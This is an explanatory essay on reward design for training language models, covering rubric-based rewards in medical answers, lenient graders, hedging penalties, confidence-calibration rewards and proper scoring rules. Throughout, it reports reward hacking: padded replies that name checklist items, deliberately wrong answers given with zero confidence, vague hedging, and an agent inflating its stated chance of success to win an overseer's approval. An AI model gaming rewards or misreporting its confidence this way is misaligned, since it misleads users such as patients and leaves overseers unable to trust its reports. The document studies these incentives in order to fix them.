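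Training rubrics often have no deductions. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on rubrics with only positive weights. They used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded a reply for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% went to criteria that make the grader check whether a claim is true or that require something to be absent. In HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

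In some rubrics, p is the probability that the rubric mentions a condition, not the probability that the patient has it. This is true of the car accident rubric because it credits several possible causes. A model can then gain by naming a condition it thinks the patient doesn't have, if rubric writers usually include it.

### When a list is an honest answer

The car accident patient asked what the cause could be, so a list of possible causes answers the question. Doctors routinely write such a list, called a *differential diagnosis*, before they have test results. "Probably appendicitis (50%), possibly a kidney stone (30%) or an ovarian cyst (20%)" tells the reader what probability the model assigns to each cause.

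A rubric that only checks for names gives the answer "It could be an ovarian cyst, a kidney stone or appendicitis" the same points whether the model is unsure which it is or 98% sure it's appendicitis. The reader can't tell which of these the model believes, and a patient who asked for the most likely cause hasn't received an answer. The order of the list doesn't affect the reward, so the model has no incentive to put the most likely condition first.

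A rubric can also grade the order in which an answer lists the possibilities. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) gives 2 points out of 5 to a list that includes a relevant diagnosis but puts the conditions in a badly wrong order, and 4 to one that uses the evidence to prioritise a suitable range of conditions. It judges the order by the information available at the time, so a sensible list doesn't lose points just because the true condition wasn't first. This matters for honesty because a model that starts with the diagnosis it considers most likely will sometimes be wrong.

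The right length for a list of diagnoses depends on how it will be used. *EarlyDx* (2026), a test of diagnosis in emergency departments, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 gave 5.78 diagnoses per visit, compared with an average of 1.43 in the reference, so at most about a quarter of the model's diagnoses could match. Recall rewards such broad lists, while F1 favors short ones. A broad list suits a doctor working through the possibilities, but if a screen shows only one working diagnosis, the model has to choose one.

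Training a model to give several answers can make its first answer less accurate. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trained a model this way. On a test of differential diagnosis, the model gave an average of 0.79 correct diagnoses per question, compared with 0.62 after ordinary training on single answers. Its first answer was right 42% of the time, compared with 50% after ordinary training.

Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, tried to reward both breadth and order in lists of pathology diagnoses. Their reward splits one point among the positions in a list, with most of it at the top, and the model receives the share for the position of the true diagnosis. At the setting they used before test results arrive, the shares for a list of three are about 0.73, 0.21 and 0.06. If a model gives appendicitis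 a 50% chance and two other diagnoses 30% and 20%, the full list scores 0.44 on average, the top two score 0.46, and appendicitis alone scores 0.50.

The same holds for every belief because the shares of credit add up to one, as they do when a grader divides the credit equally among the listed answers. A single diagnosis is always the best report under this reward, even though the reward is meant to encourage a concise list. A separate bonus of 0.1 for requesting tests that distinguish between the listed diseases might make a list the better report, depending on how the grader treats a list of one.

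Even so, Hua and colleagues observed models adding rare diseases to every case and attribute this to unusual cases in the training data. Under their formula, adding a disease lowers the expected reward if the grader matches diagnoses correctly. This behavior is therefore poor evidence that models learn to give the list that scores best.

### Higher coverage and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests how training on a weighted sum affects a model's answers as a whole. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical questions, using GRPO for 300 steps. They then used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to grade the models on HealthBench in two ways. *Coverage* is the score on each question's detailed rubric, the kind of score that training had optimised. *Appropriateness* is the score on separate criteria, written by physicians and kept out of training, such as whether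 a reply makes an emergency referral clear.

In the smaller model, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In the larger one, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Most of the decline came early, with appropriateness dropping by about 20 points within 50 steps in a repeat of the smaller model's training. Replies also grew to nearly four times their original length. To the message "My baby has a fever", the smaller model wrote 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One required a referral that wasn't buried in text. The other required the model either to find out what it needed to know or to give advice for each likely situation, which is an honest way to cover several possibilities.

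The researchers found the incentive before any training by editing the original model's answers to 300 medical questions and recording how the reward changed on a 100-point scale.

| Edit | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name an item from the checklist without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 |
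| Rephrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 |

Deleting the key advice lowered the score by no more than rephrasing raised it. If the effects are additive, an answer that drops its main recommendation and names one more item scores about 6 points higher. Adding relevant but unrequested material raised the score even more, by 22.7 points. During training, the model must guess which items are on the checklist, but wrong guesses rarely lower its score.

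The researchers then changed one feature of the training at a time. The table gives averages over three runs of the smaller model, except for the original model in the first row.

| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness | Characters per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, triple weight on critical criteria | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
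| Weighted sum, strong KL penalty | 28.4 | 49.3 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria in groups that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |

Shorter replies were hardly more appropriate, so length alone doesn't explain the fall. The questions don't explain it either, because a model trained to imitate good replies from the same collection reached 66.3. A KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving away from its starting point, preserved appropriateness mainly by preventing the model from learning much.

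The loss appeared with every judge, but its size varied. GPT-5.6-luna ranked the models in nearly the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The loss was only 8 points with a judge from the same family as the training grader. In comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the original model in 66% of the pairs on which it gave a clear and consistent verdict, and the figure for GPT-5.6-luna was 94%.

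The rubric's criteria fall into two to five groups, as in the table, and a reply earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in that group. If a model meets each of four criteria 80% of the time, independently, it earns the group's weight only 41% of the time. A reply earns nothing for meeting only some of a group's criteria, so naming an item no longer raised the reward in the edit test. The rewritten version, which the researchers call ProRubric, also gives each group a condition that voids it, such as delaying urgent care.

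Grouping the original criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and ProRubric recovered slightly more, but both models remained well below the original model. The reward still adds up the groups, so extra material can still raise the score. The single overall score did as well as ProRubric, which suggests that the benefit comes from no longer rewarding each criterion separately, whatever replaces the sum.

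In other subjects, the researchers used a general measure of how focused an answer was and how well it suited the user. The weighted sum lowered scores on this measure by 11 points in science and 7 in dialogue, but raised them by 16 in writing. The researchers could not explain the improvement in writing.

### Lenient graders and incomplete rubrics

A rubric score can also rise because the grader accepts criteria that the reply doesn't meet. To measure this, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they counted the criteria that the training grader had just begun to accept but that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected.

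Under the weak grader, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the newly earned credit was undeserved. Under the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

They sorted 53,447 such errors into three types. In 36.0%, the criterion had several parts and the reply met only some. In 34.6%, the grader credited something the reply never stated, often by inferring it from context. In the other 29.4%, the reply mentioned only a related idea or the general topic. The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same.

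The strong grader did not solve the problem. In the medical run that used it, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while the same judges without the rubric preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this happened because the rubrics contained many requirements and few penalties. Their evidence is a correlation, and they trained each model only once.

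*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to summing scores across criteria rather than to missing criteria, but its results support both explanations. In one experiment, the researchers added a criterion to every checklist, asking that the reply answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. With the weighted sum, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2. ProRubric without the new criterion raised it to 36.8, and using both raised it to 43.1, still below the original 54.1. Some gain from the new criterion is unsurprising, because it asks for much the same things as the physicians' test.

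### Which faults reward a misreport

Neither study measured the models' beliefs, so an overlong reply may still contain the advice the model considers best, and a false claim may be an honest mistake. The rewards still show which faults can let a model score highest by misreporting its beliefs.

If a rubric has no criterion that penalises naming a wrong condition, the model has a reason to list all three diagnoses without ranking them, even if the grader makes no mistakes.

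Grader error favours vague answers. Suppose a grader should accept only the exact condition, but accepts "an inflamed organ" for both appendicitis and an inflamed gallbladder. A model that assigns these conditions probabilities of 50% and 30% earns credit 80% of the time with the vague phrase, and at most 50% with a specific one. Hua and colleagues report that their grader favoured vague diagnoses that match many diseases. To counter this, they gave the grader the incorrect diagnoses considered in each original case report. If a model's diagnosis also fits most of these, the grader treats it as too vague and deducts 0.3.

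When points on one criterion can make up for points lost on another, a model loses little by omitting or burying a conclusion. This misleads a reader who assumes that the model would have put its most important advice first. Such compensation doesn't by itself encourage lists. With a deduction of 3 points, the patient with abdominal pain gets a single diagnosis, even though the rubric still adds everything up.

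Some fixes that stop points on other criteria from making up for a failure can make listing several possibilities more attractive. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the content reward to zero if a reply fails an essential criterion. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which covers questions about images, removes the credit if the grader confirms a mistake listed in the rubric. Suppose the reply about abdominal pain earns 15 points for other criteria and 5 for the true diagnosis. The table shows the average total under these kinds of rules.

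| Rule | Name none | Name the likeliest | Name the top two | Name all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with no deductions | 15 | 17.5 | 19 | 20 |
| Zero if the true diagnosis is missing | 0 | 10 | 16 | 20 |
| Zero if any named diagnosis is wrong | 15 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero in either case | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

If the rubric makes the true diagnosis essential, the advantage of naming all three diagnoses over naming one rises from 2.5 points to 10. If it instead penalises any wrong diagnosis, the model does best to name none unless it is more than 75% sure of one. Only the two rules together make the single most likely diagnosis the best answer whatever the model believes, because together they are equivalent to exact-match reward.

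Grouped criteria can have either effect, depending on what the group requires. In the car accident rubric, ProRubric gives about half of the weight to a group that fails if the reply mentions only harmless causes or states a definitive diagnosis, so the model must cover several possibilities to earn that weight. This is reasonable for a patient who asked what the cause could be, but the same group would penalise a justified firm answer if a scan had already shown the cause.

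Ignoring a random part of the rubric at each training step can improve results, but it leaves the incentive to list several possibilities in place. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on full medical rubrics. The score from the training grader rose to 72%, while the score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% and then fell. Ignoring about half of the criteria at each step raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine, and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. However, the method doesn't change the relative value of different replies on average, so if a rubric has no deduction for wrong diagnoses, naming all three is still the best report.

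### Penalising "X or Y"

Developers can also penalise hedged wording directly. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) does this for long image captions. A judge, Gemini 3 Pro, compares a model's caption with a reference caption, checks each difference against the image and counts the errors. Its instructions are to count "red or orange" or "possibly red" as an error if the image clearly shows the colour, but to accept such wording if the image is ambiguous.

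A second penalty counts hedging phrases automatically. It multiplies the reward by

exp(−0.1 × excess hedges),

where each caption gets one free hedge per 90 words. A 200-word caption may therefore contain two without any penalty. With seven, it would keep about 61% of its reward.

The researchers trained the model with and without this second penalty and tested both versions on 160 images. The penalty roughly halved the number of hedging phrases, from 1.75 to 0.89 per hundred words, but there was little sign that it made the captions more accurate. False claims fell from 1.60 to 1.52 per caption, while missing facts rose from 0.76 to 0.80. On a larger set of 3,000 images, the model's excess of errors over the reference captions rose from 0.52 to 0.68.

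Both penalties can also discourage honest uncertainty. The judge considers whether the image is clear, but a model may be unsure about a clear image because it is bad at reading signs or counting people. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that a sign says "Bank" and a 40% chance that it says "Bark". If the judge penalizes "Bank or Bark" as heavily as a false claim, the hedge is always penalized, while "Bank" is penalized only 40% of the time. The model then does best on average by stating its best guess as fact. The automatic count also includes "probably", so a caption with many hedges loses reward for telling the reader which reading is more likely.

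The error weights can reward a model for stating even unlikely details. A false claim counts as 1.6 errors, and leaving out a secondary detail counts as 1.25. If the judge detects either error and the number of differences stays the same, stating a detail with probability p adds 1.6 × (1 − p) errors on average, which is less than 1.25 whenever p is above about 22%. A model that assigns a 30% chance to a sign reading "Bank" would therefore score better on average by stating it than by leaving it out, although most readers would take the statement to mean that the model could read the sign.

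The experiment did not measure how sure the model was when it hedged. The drop in hedging could therefore mean that the model stopped avoiding claims it was confident about, that it began to state guesses as facts, or both.

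## Asking for a confidence alongside a partly credited answer

A model can give one specific answer and state its uncertainty as a number instead of hedging its wording. "1890, 40% confident" gives a reader the model's best guess about the bridge and a reason not to rely on it. Training a model to answer this way requires rewarding the number as well as the answer, and rewarding the number can change which answer earns the most reward.

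### RLCR: a confidence reward for right-or-wrong answers

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced a reward that avoids this problem when every answer is simply right or wrong. They call it RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and the probability q that the answer is right, and earns

R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term is exact-match reward and the second is the penalty from the Brier score. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

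p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by stating q = p, which gives an expected reward of p². Since p² rises with p, the most probable answer still has the highest expected reward. In the bridge case, "1890, 40%" earns 0.16 on average and "1900, 30%" earns 0.09.

Some proper scoring rules, such as the logarithmic score, don't work here. That score is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. If it replaced the Brier term, a model that had a 50% chance of being right and reported that chance would have an expected reward of 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19. It could get a reward of 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero.

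Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which comes with paragraphs to read. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The table also gives averages for six datasets not used in training. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right.

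| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other datasets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Exact match | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Exact match, with a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After training on mathematics problems, the RLCR and exact-match models were again about equally accurate on such problems (72.7% and 72.9%), but the RLCR model's calibration error was 0.10, compared with 0.26 for the exact-match model. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward, since merely prompting the exact-match model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. On unfamiliar datasets the RLCR model remained overconfident, and its confidences in incompatible answers to the same question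 often added up to more than 100%.

### What happens if the answer earns partial credit

The RLCR theorem covers only right-or-wrong answers. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, extend it to many other confidence rewards but leave partial credit to future work. The same algebra shows what would happen if a developer simply replaced c with a credit s between 0 and 1. The expected reward becomes

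E[s] − Var(s) − (q − E[s])²,

where E[s] is the answer's expected credit and Var(s) is the variance of that credit. The best confidence to state is now the expected credit. Once the model states it, the answer is worth E[s] − Var(s), so the reward penalises any answer whose credit is uncertain.

An answer that is sure to earn 0.6 is then worth 0.60. An answer with a 70% chance of full marks and a 30% chance of nothing is worth only 0.70 − 0.21 = 0.49, although its expected credit is higher. In the original RLCR, subtracting the variance doesn't change how answers rank, because the variance is always p(1 − p) and p − p(1 − p) = p², which increases with p. With partial credit, a vague answer can have a much lower variance than a specific one with a similar expected credit.

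The next table applies the formula to three earlier examples. The vague sentence about the minister has a similarity of 0.6 to each possible reference, and the model is 80% sure that the bird is a carrion crow.

| Answer | Expected credit | Variance | Expected reward with a confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge: 1890 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Bridge: 1900 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Minister: tax scandal | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.55 |
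| Minister: "difficult circumstances" | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Bird: carrion crow | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Bird: "some kind of crow" | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |

Partial credit alone favours the less likely year for the bridge, and the confidence term more than doubles that year's lead. In the other two cases, partial credit alone favours the specific answer, but adding the confidence term makes the vague one better. With that term, the model needs to be about 84% sure of the species, instead of 70%, for naming it to be the better choice. A developer who asked for a confidence to make hedged answers unnecessary would therefore strengthen the incentive to hedge.

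### Removing the bonus for middling credit

Multiplying out the reward shows where the problem comes from:

s − (q − s)² = 2qs − q² + s(1 − s).

The last term doesn't depend on the stated confidence. It is zero when the credit is 0 or 1 and reaches 0.25 at half credit, so it acts as a bonus for middling results. Dropping it leaves

R = 2qs − q²,

which is identical to RLCR for right-or-wrong answers. Its expected value is (E[s])² − (q − E[s])². The best confidence is still the expected credit, but now the best answer is the one with the highest expected credit, whatever its variance. The sure 0.6 is worth 0.36 and the 70% chance of full marks is worth 0.49. The scandal sentence and the carrion crow regain their lead.

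*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) interprets the right-or-wrong version as a series of bets, one for each threshold t between 0 and 1. A model whose confidence q is at least t answers and receives c − t, while a less confident model abstains and receives nothing. Adding up the rewards over all thresholds and doubling the total gives 2qc − q². The interpretation also works for partial credit, where each bet gives s − t and is worth taking exactly when the expected credit exceeds t.

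The repair stops the confidence reward from adding to the incentive to hedge, but partial credit still gives the model a reason to hedge, so the most likely answer may not be the best one to report. For the bridge, "1900, 65%" earns 0.42 on average, while "1890, 55%" earns 0.30, even though 1890 is the most likely year. Most readers would also misunderstand the 65%, which is the credit the model expects. The chance that the bridge opened in 1900 is only 30%, so the 65% is a misreport if the question asked how likely the answer is to be right.

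A developer might therefore give partial credit for the answer but grade the confidence against exact correctness. *FireWorldBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about fires, scores models this way. A response that fills in eight of nine required items earns 8/9 for accuracy but counts as incorrect in the Brier score for its confidence. This causes no problem when the two scores are separate measurements.

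Combining partial credit and a confidence penalty into one training reward would encourage deliberate omissions. Suppose a model is certain of eight items and 50% sure of the ninth. If it fills in all nine, its expected credit is 0.94, but even an honest confidence of 50% brings a penalty of 0.25, leaving 0.69. If it leaves the ninth item blank, it knows the response is incomplete, so it can state a confidence of zero without penalty and keep 0.89.

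### Which questions about an answer can be rewarded

A better-designed penalty would not solve this problem. *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2026) examines when researchers who pay people for a decision can also pay them for an honest statement about it, such as how sure they are, without changing the decision.

Scoring a stated confidence alongside the answer can reward a deliberately wrong answer. Suppose someone taking a quiz considers three of four options equally likely and knows that the fourth is wrong. A right answer earns half a point, and the stated confidence earns up to one point under the Brier score. Guessing among the three plausible options and honestly stating 33% earns an average of 0.17 + 0.78 = 0.94 points (rounded). Choosing the fourth option and stating 0% earns a full point. If a right answer were worth one point, as in RLCR, guessing would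 earn an average of 1.11 points, and the incentive to answer wrongly would disappear.

In Pęski and Stewart's model, a person chooses an answer a, which earns u(a, y) when the truth is y, and then reports the expected value of a quantity X(a, y). If X is 1 for an exact hit and 0 otherwise, the report is the chance of being exactly right. A payment scheme succeeds if, for every possible belief, the best strategies are exactly those pairing an answer that was already best with an honest report.

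They prove that such a scheme always exists if X is the payoff, the payoff plus an amount that depends only on the truth, or a rescaled version of either. Expected credit therefore qualifies. Expected regret (how much more the ideal answer would have earned) also qualifies, because the ideal answer's payoff depends only on the truth. The chance of being exactly right qualifies under exact-match reward, where it is proportional to the expected payoff, but often fails under partial credit.

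For the quantities that qualify, they use the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, a standard payment method in economics. When the quantity is a credit s between 0 and 1, the researcher draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the person's stated value q is at least as high as the random number, the person wins a prize with probability s. Otherwise, the random number is the probability of winning. The overall chance of the prize is (1 + 2qs − q²)/2, so the mechanism creates the same incentives as the repaired reward.

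To find out which quantities fail, Pęski and Stewart look at ties. They call two answers *adjacent* if some belief makes both of them best and every other answer worse. The *adjacency graph* joins each adjacent pair with a line. If the truth is a whole number from 0 to 4 and the grader uses squared error, the best answer is the number closest to the mean of the belief. Only consecutive numbers can then be adjacent, so the graph joins 0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4. Under exact match, any two answers tie for best when each has a probability of 50%, so the graph joins every pair.

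A successful reward scheme must preserve these ties. An example under squared error uses three beliefs, the third of which is an even mixture of the first two.

| Belief | Truth is 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| Mixture | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% |

All three beliefs have a mean of 1.5, so answers 1 and 2 tie under each. If a payment scheme successfully rewarded reporting the true chance of being exactly right, "1, with 30% confidence" would be a best report under all three. Under the mixture, it would earn the average of the highest possible payments under A and B.

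"2, with 30% confidence" would also be honest under the mixture, so it would need the same expected score. But the honest confidence in 2 is 60% under A and 0% under B, so this answer is dishonest under both and gets less than the highest possible expected score in each case. Its average under the mixture is therefore too low. No scoring rule can meet both requirements. Asking for expected credit instead avoids the contradiction because tied answers have the same expected credit.

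Pęski and Stewart show that asking for the chance of being within a fixed margin also fails under squared error when there are at least five possible values. They also prove that a grader that gives half credit to a guess one step from the truth cannot reward a stated chance of being exactly right without changing some people's guesses.

A similar problem arises with total scores on a test. A researcher can reward an honest statement of the expected score, but not of the chance of beating a pass mark. If the same four-option question appears four times, someone rewarded for being sure of at least one point can give four different answers, even though giving the most likely answer every time would maximise the expected score. A model asked for its chance of passing a rubric could have the same incentive to spread its answers.

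These results require the scheme to work for every belief, so a flawed reward might still be harmless for the beliefs a model actually has. They also assume that the person reports a single number. The obstacle disappears if the person reports a full probability distribution, because the researcher can calculate any of these quantities from it.

### Do models learn to give wrong answers?

Tan and colleagues tested whether training produces the deliberately wrong answers that some confidence rewards make optimal. They first identified which rewards are safe for right-or-wrong grading, among all those that give f(q) for a right answer and g(q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. In a safe reward, honest confidence must be optimal, higher confidence must never reduce f or increase g, and a right answer stated with almost no confidence must receive at least as much as a wrong one.

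The last condition is enough because, when the model reports honestly, a small rise in its chance of being right changes its expected reward in proportion to f(q) − g(q), and this gap is smallest at zero confidence. RLCR only just meets the condition, because both payments are zero there. Doubling the Brier penalty would violate it, since a right answer at zero confidence would earn −1 and a wrong one would still earn 0.

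The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with several rewards on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed. When the model's chance of being right is below the value in the table's second column, it gets more reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer.

| Reward | Wrong answer pays below | Accuracy: easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match only | Never | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
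| RLCR | Never | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| RLCR with double the penalty | 50% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Exact match plus logarithmic score | 65% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score only | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The results closely match the theory. Accuracy fell more under the logarithmic score than under the doubled penalty, and the relative loss was greatest on hard questions, where the model would most often be below the threshold. Some trained models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. These results show much more directly than the search-agent and rubric experiments that a model can learn to give whichever report earns the most reward, although the researchers inferred the models' uncertainty from question difficulty instead of measuring it.

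The same rewards had very different effects on other data. On one set of mathematics problems, the doubled penalty and the logarithmic score each reduced accuracy to almost zero. On another, the doubled penalty lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point at every level of difficulty. Low accuracy doesn't prove that the incentive caused it. On the first set of problems, accuracy on easy questions was only 33% with one reward that satisfied all the conditions, compared with 53% with exact match.

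RLCR itself has had mixed results with search agents. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen models to search Wikipedia and answer questions. The table gives accuracy averaged over three test sets.

| Model | Exact match | RLCR | RLCR with one third of the penalty | Extra reward for right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 35.1% | 22.6% | 36.3% | 37.1% |
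| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 52.2% | 46.1% | 53.7% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 44.8% | 32.7% | 43.1% | 44.4% |

Xuan and colleagues describe the drop under RLCR as reward hacking, but a weak incentive on hard questions is a likelier explanation. An answer with a higher chance of being right always has a higher expected reward under RLCR, so deliberate failure is never the best strategy if the model has a plausible answer. But raising that chance from 5% to 15% adds only 0.02 to the expected reward, compared with 0.10 under exact match. A model that gives up on such questions and states zero confidence therefore loses almost no reward, and it doesn't have to learn to search well.

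The confidence scores fit this explanation. On one test set, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 34.8% to 21.2%, while its calibration error fell from 0.61 to 0.03. A model that always answers "Unknown" with zero confidence has no calibration error. The smallest model's confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, as it would if the model had stopped attempting difficult questions.

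The last column of the table shows the reward that Xuan and colleagues designed to prevent this. A right answer always earns at least 1, and a wrong one never earns more than 0. The formula weights the confidence terms for right and wrong answers separately, and honest confidence is optimal only if the two weights are equal.

RLCR did not reduce accuracy this way in every experiment. He et al. trained models with 4 and 30 billion parameters and pooled the results from eight benchmarks. The smaller model scored 57.4% after RLCR and 58.2% after exact-match training, while the larger one scored 64.2% after RLCR and 64.0% after exact-match training. These models answered without searching, which may have made it easier to learn from the weaker incentive.

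He and colleagues compared RLCR with a method in which the user states a required accuracy and the model either answers or abstains. The penalty for a wrong answer rises with the required accuracy. They attribute the failure of an earlier attempt at this method to GRPO, which usually divides each reward by the spread of rewards for the same question. If the attempts at a question earn only two different rewards, this division removes all information about the size of the penalty.

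Without that division, and with the largest penalties scaled down, the 4-billion-parameter model learned to respond to the required accuracy. As the requirement rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions it abstained on rose from 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its remaining answers rose from about 68% to 81%. Calculations of the best report assume that the sizes of rewards matter, so standard training can weaken an incentive that appears strong in those calculations.

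Comparing methods by calibration error is also difficult because the measure depends on accuracy as well as on how a model assigns confidence, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*. If two models always state 80%, and one is right 70% of the time and the other 50%, their calibration errors are 0.10 and 0.30 even though they assign confidence in the same way. When the researchers compared models at equal accuracy, many apparent advantages shrank or reversed.

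It is also unclear how much a Brier term adds when other rewards already encourage useful confidences. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds rewards based on how many questions a model can answer within a given tolerance for error, and finds that removing the Brier term makes little difference or helps.

### When a high confidence earns something extra

Even a reward that makes honest confidence optimal can fail if the model also benefits from its stated confidence in another way. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, analyse an AI agent that reports its chance of succeeding at a task. The agent earns a proper score for the report, and also gets permission to act if the report is high enough.

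Suppose the score is the Brier score and approval is worth 0.09 points to the agent. The overseer wants to approve tasks with at least a 40% chance of success, so it approves any report of 40% or more. An agent that believes its chance is 20% loses an expected (0.4 − 0.2)² = 0.04 points by reporting 40%, but gains 0.09 from being approved. By the same calculation, any agent that believes its chance is between 10% and 40% has a reason to report 40%.

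The overseer can correct for this by requiring a report of 70%. An agent with a 40% chance then loses exactly 0.09 points by exaggerating, so only agents at or above 40% find it worthwhile. The overseer now approves the right tasks, but every agent with a chance between 40% and 70% reports 70%, so other readers can no longer tell from the number how likely the task is to succeed.

An approval probability that rises in a straight line with the report would do less damage. Under the Brier score, it would inflate every report by the same amount, except those it would push above 100%, and a reader who knew the amount could subtract it. But such a rule also approves some bad tasks and rejects some good ones. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that the overseer's best rule is never a straight line, as long as permission isn't valuable enough to make exaggeration worthwhile for everyone. They credit Craig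 Boutilier's earlier work with the underlying result that rules of other shapes make honest reports suboptimal.

The same numbers apply to the repaired reward for partly credited answers, because it also deducts the square of any misstatement. If a rubric added 0.09 points for a stated confidence of at least 70%, a model with an expected credit of 0.5 would gain by stating 70%. The bonus would not change which answer is best for the model, because at any stated confidence above zero, an answer with a higher expected credit still gets a higher reward on average.

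## Rewarding nearness when the report is a full probability distribution

If a model reports a probability for every possible answer, a strictly proper scoring rule gives the best expected score only to its true belief, but the usual rules don't reward nearness. Suppose a river gauge can show low, medium or high water, and it shows low. One forecaster gave low and medium 50% each, and another gave low and high 50% each. The Brier score adds up the squared error for each outcome, which comes to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for both forecasters. But the first forecast was more useful to a farmer deciding whether to move cattle off the flood plain, because it ruled out high water.

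### The ranked probability score

The *ranked probability score* does distinguish the two forecasters. It adds up the single-event Brier scores for the cumulative events "low" and "medium or lower", and a lower score is better.

| Report (low, medium, high) | Penalty for "low" | Penalty for "medium or lower" | Ranked score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
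| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The ranked score is proper because each Brier score in the sum is. A forecaster minimizes her average penalty for "low" by stating her true probability of it, and the same goes for "medium or lower". Any distribution other than her honest one misstates at least one of these probabilities and raises her average penalty, so the score is strictly proper.

If neighbouring outcomes are one unit apart, another formula gives the same number:

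ranked score = (average distance from the report to the truth) − ½ × (average distance between two independent draws from the report).

The first term rewards nearness. The second reduces the penalty for reports that are spread out, and without it the score would not be proper. Schoenfield (2022), in *Accuracy and Verisimilitude*, imagines someone who is 90% confident that there are eight planets and 10% confident that there is one. The table shows the penalties this person should expect.

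| Report | Average distance only | Ranked score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% eight, 10% one (honest) | 1.26 | 0.63 |
| 90% eight, 10% seven | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 100% eight | 0.70 | 0.70 |

If the penalty is the average distance alone, the person can lower their expected penalty by moving the 10% from "one planet" to "seven planets", even though they are sure there are not seven. Claiming certainty lowers it even more. Under the ranked score, the person expects to do best by reporting their actual beliefs.

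### Oddie's case that nearness and propriety conflict

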